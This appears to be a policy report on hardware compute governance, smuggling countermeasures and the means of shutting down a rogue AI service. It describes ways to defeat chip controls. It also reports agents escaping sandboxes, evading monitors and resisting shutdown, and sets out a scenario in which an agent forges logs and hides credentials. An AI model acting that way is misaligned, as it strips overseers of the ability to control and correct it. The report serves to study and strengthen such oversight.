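A location check is meant to detect accelerators moved to a forbidden country. In the version that uses network delay, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't speed it up to make the chip seem closer than it is.

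A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because a busy network also adds delay. The server therefore has to be near the permitted site, and a failed check is a reason to send an inspector but doesn't prove smuggling. The main weakness is that a smuggler could extract the signing key, as researchers have done with keys from server processors, put it in a cheap computer near the trusted server, and ship the accelerator abroad.

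The check also doesn't identify the user. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use accelerators in another country without importing any. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules against such remote access in November 2026.

### Usage records

A usage record measures how much work the accelerators have done, so that an inspector can compare the total with a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and network traffic, and reusing them would be the cheapest approach. Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. Another proposal puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The blocks would need under 40,000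 transistors each, adding at most half a per cent to the H100's 80 billion, but they would be exposed across the chip's surface with no single protective boundary.

Counting operations on each chip separately is not enough, because a training run uses thousands of chips. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model, or describe one large run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that whenever a chip sends data to another, it should include a list of all the chips that contributed to that data and how many operations each performed.

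Listing each accelerator's operations separately prevents double counting. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the true total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. For a million accelerators, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the accelerators normally exchange.

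The hardest part is handling data from outside the system. A developer could save a half-trained model, bring it back in disguised as ordinary training data and restart the operation count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data, or that the accelerators accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting. An honest developer would also have to wait for new data, although small amounts could enter at once if the system logged them.

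Cloud companies can produce a rougher record from outside the chip. Software that analysed power use, network traffic and similar signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

### Licences that expire

An accelerator with an expiring licence stops working on a set date unless it receives a new licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A processor on the device checks the signature and the date, and halts the accelerator if it has no valid licence. The regulator can refuse renewal until the owner shows that past use complied with the rules.

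An owner can block a remote stop command by unplugging a cable, but that doesn't supply the new licence a chip needs to keep working under this method. Petrie and Aarne note that licences can arrive by any channel, so the method also works behind an air gap, where a courier or a one-way link could deliver them.

The length of the licence involves a trade-off. If each chip renews every T days, one that renewed just before a decision to stop can run for almost T more days. An outage of the renewal service has the same effect on honest users as a decision to stop, and if it lasts longer than T days it halts them all. When renewals are spread evenly over time, a fraction t/T of the chips reaches its expiry date within t days:

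| Licence length | Chips still running a week after a stop decision | Chips halted by a three-day outage | Renewals a year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | All | 36.5 million |
| 7 days | None | 43% | 5.2 million |
| 30 days | 77% | 10% | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | 92% | 3% | About 406,000 |

Renewing licences early protects honest users from outages but delays a shutdown. If each chip renewed its 30-day licence after 15 days, it would always have at least 15 days left. A two-week outage would then stop no chips, but a decision to shut them down would have no effect for the first 15 days. Expiring licences therefore seem better suited to preventing years of unauthorised use than to halting a model that is doing harm today.

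The owner may also attack the signature check with a timed voltage change, which enclosures need sensors to detect. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a chip counts working time instead of reading a clock, its owner can save up permitted hours by leaving it idle and use them after renewals have ended.

### The guarantee processor in flexHEG

The flexHEG design, whose enclosure an earlier section described, can combine usage records with licences. Its guarantee processor, a small computer beside or inside the accelerator, checks the accelerator's work against a rule. In the simplest arrangement it only monitors the accelerator, for instance by measuring power use. An owner might feed it false readings, so Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, in which all data and instructions for the accelerator would have to pass through a point that the guarantee processor controls.

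They think the best place for the gate is the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already replace this component with another manufacturer's, so an outside team could build a modified one without redesigning the accelerator. A limit on the size of a training run might work as follows:

1. The developer's software declares each operation, such as the multiplication of two tables of numbers, as the accelerator performs it.
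2. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results.
3. It adds the operations to a log and compares the total with the limit.
4. If the run is within the limit, it signs a certificate to that effect, which discloses nothing else about the model. If the run exceeds the limit, it stops passing data to the accelerator.

The guarantee processor can also control the keys that encrypt traffic between accelerators. If only 1,000 approved devices can decrypt a run's data, the developer can't secretly add more.

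At large sites, the log would grow too fast for any single device to store it for long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. The guarantee processors would have to summarise the log together. Operation counts are fairly easy to summarise, but it is much harder to decide automatically whether a workload is, say, reinforcement learning. A developer wrongly accused of breaking a rule might have to reveal secret work to prove its innocence. The design's physical weak point is the enclosure, which a state might be able to defeat.

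The rules also have to change as AI does. Each guarantee processor would accept an update only if k of n named parties had signed it, so that no single government or company could impose one. If licence renewals needed four signatures out of five, any two parties could halt everybody's accelerators by refusing to sign. If renewals needed only three, halting the accelerators would take three refusals, but three parties could also keep them running against the wishes of the other two.

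Petrie and Aarne mention a safeguard that would always let the accelerators run at a reduced minimum speed, whatever the signatories decided. The minimum is difficult to set because a high one would leave the signatories little control, while a low one would not protect users. If someone later found a security flaw in the safeguard, the signatories could not fix it without the users' cooperation.

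### Checking the past and binding the future

As with the enclosures described earlier, a seal that reveals tampering deters a country only while it wants to hide its cheating. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, because intact seals let inspectors rely on the usage records. A promise about future use also needs a tamper response, which disables the accelerator before a country that has openly withdrawn from the agreement can remove the controls.

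Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than absolute protection against tampering. This standard is sensible for a treaty whose members want to stay in it. If a country decides to withdraw, tamper evidence gives the other members early warning, but the country keeps its accelerators.

### Why built-in controls would take years

The estimate given earlier, that chips with built-in protection would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over the most advanced AI work, is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation for older accelerators to stop being useful for that work. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

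The design time is a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. The replacement time is based on data from the research institute Epoch AI on the growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. Old accelerators lose importance because new ones soon outnumber and outperform them, so if growth slowed, replacement would take longer. Ansari quotes a separate estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for widespread use, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more countries and companies, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the same controls.

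Adding parts to existing accelerators could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in 2 to 4 years if the parts proved easy to fit. A firmware update could be quicker still, but it would need the manufacturers' signatures and rely on whatever physical protection the chips already had.

### A retrofit that relies on guarded sites

Rival governments may not want to wait, and may never trust a chip that the other side has designed. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for that situation. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the paper is a working draft that invites experts to correct it. The system leaves the accelerators unchanged and would check them in four steps:

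1. Devices called taps copy the traffic on the site's network cables and compute a short fingerprint of each piece of work.
2. The inspecting government receives the signed fingerprints, while the data stay with the owner.
3. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers.
4. Those computers confirm that the data match the fingerprints, repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

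Each government relies on its own simple processors, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. Several devices compute the same result, and a mismatch exposes a fault or an attempt to cheat. The only parts both sides must trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect.

In exchange, the system depends heavily on people. Cameras, sensors and perhaps guards from several countries have to watch who enters the building and which devices they touch. Cankaya doubts that seals and enclosures alone will be sufficient against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. The two designs therefore fail in different circumstances:

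| | Built-in flexHEG | MIRI's retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check takes place | At each accelerator, while it works | On the network cables, with samples rerun later |
| What both sides have to trust | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Guards, inspections and simple analogue parts |
| Time needed | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips | Weeks or months, as an aim |
| Can it block forbidden work? | Yes | No, it finds the work afterwards |
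| If the owner openly withdraws | A tamper response can disable the accelerators | The owner keeps working accelerators |

Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet tested these design targets at a working site.

False alarms could be more damaging here than at a commercial data centre. A fingerprint might fail to match because a government cheated, or because a cosmic ray changed a single bit. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed mismatches as faults, a government could cheat undetected. The two sides would have to measure the normal error rate and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches above that rate. The taps also cover only the sites that inspectors know about.

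### Backdoors, foreign control and smuggled chips

The argument for these mechanisms is that they could enforce a rule on machines the rule-maker doesn't control. Chip manufacturers object to this outside control. Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a permanent flaw that users could not remove. Its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where an unexpected halt could kill people. The company cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip to which the US government kept access. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the existence of government access undermined people's trust.

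Supporters of these controls can answer some of the objections. The flexHEG design is meant to be public, and Petrie and Aarne would let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from three manufacturers and taking a majority vote, so that a backdoor in one processor could not determine the result. Legislators could exempt GPUs in hospitals and control towers from the controls.

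Openness doesn't resolve the objection that the control would give attackers a new target. Many chips already accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a thief with the signing key would be dangerous even without a licensing system, but would still have to get malicious firmware onto each machine. With expiring licences, an attacker could halt every accelerator by disabling the renewal service for long enough. The objection is strongest against mechanisms that disable chips, because a false halt could stop a hospital's software. It is rather weak against mechanisms that only report, since a false location report would send an inspector on a wasted journey.

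Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres. Nvidia denied that one existed. If chips needed a licence renewed from the United States, such suspicions would have a real basis, and whoever held the renewal keys could use them against a commercial or political rival. Sharing the keys reduces that danger, but it doesn't help a government that suspects the chip itself. The MIRI retrofit has an advantage because it leaves each side with its own trusted hardware.

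Chips already sold are another gap, because new rules can't add a guarantee processor to an accelerator whose owner refuses to cooperate. There may be many such accelerators. Reports cited by the office of US senator Mike Rounds identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These accelerators will gradually matter less for training the most advanced models, but they can still run finished ones, which takes far fewer machines.

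### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location tool

The first legal requirement for such mechanisms may come from the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Earlier that month, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

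Unnamed sources told Eastland that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the Act in the annual defence bill (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act's wording covers more than the location tracking that summaries often mention. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site count as one. ZDNet Korea adds that this version does not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote disabling, and that the department may waive some of the rules.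 Rehman, who has no legal background, reasonably objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. A customer who knows the date of an audit can rearrange the chips beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this account.

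In December 2025, Nvidia described its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. An executive at one of Nvidia's resellers called the new US export rules "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped them get approval.

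The tool is a program on the server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, it also checks the GPUs' identity and firmware each day through attestation, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper chips. How the tool locates a GPU is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server data and communication delays, but Nvidia's technical description gives no method, and TecnoAndroid notes that the company gave neither the precise method nor a starting date. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply.

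Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a GPU off. TechSpot explains that Nvidia may be able to see that a chip is in a forbidden region but has no technical means of deactivating it. Customers install the program themselves, so a smuggler can leave it out. Investigators would notice the missing GPU only if they compared the reports with a list of what each customer had bought.

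## Shutting down an AI service, from software to electricity

Accelerators with built-in controls are still years from general use, so anyone who wants to stop an AI service today has to act on its software, buildings, cables and power supplies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges these means as a ladder of six steps. It covers loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system adequately. It excludes misuse and ordinary breakdowns because both have an owner whom officials can order to act.

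Cutting the electricity comes last on the ladder because it is the least precise and most costly response. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer, which processes invoices for thousands of businesses. The model runs on rented machines at two data centres with known addresses. One morning the agent starts breaking into the computers of its customers' suppliers. The actors in this table come from the white paper, while the times and side effects are rough estimates for the example:

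| Step | Who acts | Likely time | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm that deployed the model | Minutes to weeks | Nothing |
| 2. Cutting network access and credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes, if they know every credential | Other software that shares the credentials |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model |
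| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | Minutes if willing, days or more with a court order | Perhaps other tenants' services |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operator | Days or more | Every service on the same connections |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Unknown | The whole site, once its backup power runs out |

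### Noticing that something is wrong

The first step in shutting down an AI service is detecting a problem. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Automated systems now examine an agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such a sign. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

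An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitoring detected it. That would be a great improvement on July, when OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, according to OpenAI, the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for. For the company's more capable models, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of that work.

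OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would save the half-hour that human judgement takes, but they would also remove the people who could recognise a false alarm. If the monitoring checked 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would stop ten harmless sessions daily. Those stops would be a minor nuisance for an invoice service, but they would be expensive if each one interrupted a large training run.

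Missed attacks are the bigger worry. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. An operator therefore can't be confident that nothing is wrong just because its monitoring shows nothing unusual.

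### Credentials and network access

An agent uses credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that programs present to each other, to reach other systems. Revoking them can stop one agent while the rest of the service continues. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes a security executive who advises companies to give each agent its own identity, so that administrators can withdraw its access through the cloud provider's normal controls. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that takes a similar approach and can block a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

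This step fails if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues write that agents have already acquired and used such credentials. If the invoice agent had permission to create accounts, it could create a spare one for itself, and administrators who revoked every credential on their list would miss it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises that emergency controls may also have to cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. Without its model, an agent program can't choose new actions, even if it still has working credentials.

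Instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect after it is stopped. If it has told a bank's system to make a payment, stopping the agent does not cancel the payment, and somebody has to check whether the bank still can.

### Halting the model

The developer can shut the model down on every server it controls. The software that manages a cluster usually restarts any program that stops, so engineers have to cancel the instruction to keep the model running as well as end its processes. All customers then lose access to the model, including those who used it safely.

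The US Commerce Department's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how broad such a stop can be. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide. Cutting off access this way fails if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control, such as the bank's in the earlier example.

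### The building and its cables

If the developer can't or won't act, the data-centre operator can switch off the machines. In a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space, the operator would ideally open only the circuit breakers that feed the racks running the AI. An operator who doesn't know which racks those are has to switch off a whole hall, and the other tenants lose their services too. Cutting the power also erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need to find out what the agent did. An operator with a few minutes to spare would probably do better to unplug the network cables first.

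Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but getting one would take time. Even a well-meaning operator might hesitate, because a mistaken shutdown could breach its contract with the tenant.

Officials could instead order other companies to disconnect the site from the internet. The model would keep running but could no longer reach its victims. The order would have to cover every carrier that serves the site, and perhaps the exchanges where carriers' networks meet, since a single missed path would leave the model connected. Suppose five carriers serve a site and each has a 90 per cent chance of complying within a day. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 59 per cent (0.9^5). Colgan and colleagues also consider the legal powers for such an order ill-suited,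 untested or both.

### Whether US officials could cut the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

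The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power flowing. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) describe how the second Trump administration used powers designed for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. One of these powers, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Secretary compel companies to generate electricity or connect to the grid. A federal appeals court has struck down one of the coal-plant orders, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). The court held that the section is a narrow last resort for immediate threats to the grid's reliability.

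The Energy Department's regulations define an emergency under Section 202(c) as an unexpected shortage of electricity, which a rogue AI would not normally cause. Compelling a company to supply power is also very different from ordering it to disconnect a customer. The ruling, which Benesch reported about three weeks after the white paper came out, concerned a coal plant in Michigan, not AI, but it strengthens the white paper's conclusion.

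Colgan and colleagues chose a main scenario less severe than a threat to all of civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In it, a developer licenses its model's weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of them. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

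This agent is only moderately dangerous, yet it defeats the first three steps of the ladder. The data-centre operator could still switch off the leased racks, so officials would need the grid only if the operator also failed to act. If four safeguards each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures are not independent, because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown and tamper with the computers that would carry it out. It is uncertain whether an agent could do all of this, but the objection to multiplying the probabilities is sound.

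The white paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. A finished model is hard to locate because it can run at many small sites, some of which may be outside US jurisdiction. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

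### Backup power in Northern Virginia

A data centre that loses grid power normally keeps running. Batteries take over at once and carry the load until diesel generators start, usually within a minute or so. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. They produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, so a site that uses 100 megawatts burns about 25,000 litres an hour, or 1.2 million litres in two days. Officials who had cut the grid supply could also turn back fuel lorries, but they would still have to wait for the tanks to empty.

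Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. Northern Virginia, which has an exceptionally dense cluster of data centres, has had at least four:

- In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at once, according to Quartz (2026).
- In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched over together when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*.
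- In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, reports.
- In July 2026, a line fault in Ashburn sent data centres to their emergency supplies, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3,000 megawatts almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

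The substation fire is the most relevant to a shutdown, because several days would give a rogue agent plenty of time to copy itself. The other three show that dozens of buildings can switch to backup power at once.

A sudden disconnection also endangers everyone else on the grid. When a large load vanishes, power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers are using, and grid operators have to correct the imbalance quickly. Quartz reports that in 2024 operators had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes lights flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected. Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that reliability rules should cover how these sites behave. Grid operators could reduce the danger by lowering the supply gradually, but that would give the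 agent more time before it loses power.

Officials would mainly want to cut a data centre's grid supply when its operator refused to cooperate, but such an operator would also leave the generators running. The US Energy Department relied on this ability to run without the grid in July 2026, when it told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave so that residents had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

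### Sites with their own power stations

Some new sites continuously generate much of their own electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has installed eight turbines made from old aircraft engines to supply its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, according to Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026). Each can produce up to 50 megawatts, for a total of 400. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Both companies are avoiding the long wait for a grid connection, which takes about seven years for 100 megawatts in Northern Virginia. A site with converted jet engines can open within two years.

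Cutting grid power would not shut down a site that generates all its own electricity. Officials would have to close its gas pipeline instead, and would need legal authority for that too. Even then, the site could keep running for a while if it had stored fuel.

Running an AI site entirely off the grid is difficult, though. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), one supplier of on-site power says that a gigawatt AI site's demand can drop by half and recover every few seconds. These swings strain the connected equipment. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know too little about how reliable off-grid sites are and may decline to finance them. Off-grid sites also need many of the scarce components that grid-connected sites use, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical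 Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. Many large sites will therefore probably keep a grid connection.

A utility could secure the right to reduce a site's power before connecting it. At OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia, the local utility has the right to cut up to 1,000 of the 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*. The agreement is meant to protect households' supply, and it falls far short of a shutdown because it leaves the campus 2,200 megawatts. But it shows that an AI company will accept a contract that lets an outside party reduce its power.

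Protecting data centres from attacks and outages could make an AI service harder to shut down. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that the government designate data centres as critical infrastructure, protect them against physical and digital attack, and treat spare capacity as necessary to keep computing going if one site fails. The danger is real, because an attack on a data centre can disrupt other essential services, but the same spare capacity could keep a rogue agent running after officials had shut down one of its sites.

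Companies have also proposed data centres in orbit, powered by solar panels. A utility could not disconnect these, nor could an engineer walk in and open a breaker. The operator would have to send the stop command by radio and rely on the satellite's own signals to confirm that it had worked. If the satellite communicated only through a few ground stations, officials could isolate it by closing them, but any model on board would keep running.

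A control inside the accelerators would work regardless of their power source. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each chip should halt unless it receives an authorised message every minute. This is in effect a one-minute licence, so even a brief outage of the renewal service would halt the chips.

### The pauses of 2026

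In summer and autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own training and testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that smaller runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its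 AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models in September, after an agent escaped onto the internet during training. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses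 they had used, and it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards. After the July attack, it kept a few connections for measurements, logs and identity checks, but the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. A system can therefore get out through a connection that staff use to supervise it from outside.

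METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

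### When an ordinary shutdown is enough

Most AI services would be much easier to stop than the agent in the white paper. The most capable models need servers full of accelerators, usually in a data centre whose owner is known and normally has no wish to shelter a rogue system. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far, but he calls stopping AI globally almost impossible.

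The 2026 pauses support him, because OpenAI and Anthropic halted important work through ordinary management decisions. But OpenAI kept working on customer products during its August pause, so it did not give up its main income. Vermeer himself doubts that companies have enough incentive to use a kill switch, even a simple one, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors.

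*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more pessimistic, arguing that companies have repeatedly explained away warning signs and that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans until it had already escaped. The pauses are good evidence that companies do sometimes stop work after a warning. But they don't address concealment, because a company can pause only work it has recognised as dangerous. In experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, although it is uncertain how far this applies to models in ordinary use.

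Even a cooperative company can lose hours if it has to decide during an emergency who is allowed to shut down which systems. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. For the invoice service, those policies would include keeping an up-to-date list of the agent's credentials. Someone on every shift at both data centres would also need to know which breakers to open and have permission to open them.

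## Deployments that cannot be undone

If both data centres in the invoice example switch off the right racks within an hour, the agent stops, but anyone with a copy of the model's weights can still run the model elsewhere. Thousands of businesses also can't process their invoices, and by the afternoon some of them will want the service back. Copies and dependence are separate problems, since a company could delete every copy of a model and leave its customers without a service they need, or publish the weights of a model that nobody needs.

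### Copies outside the developer's reach

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download and keep them. Removing the download page deletes none of these copies, and a single copy is enough to spread the model again. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the model and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request. The chance that no copy survives is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Popular models have far more downloads than that, and nobody has a full list of who downloaded them.

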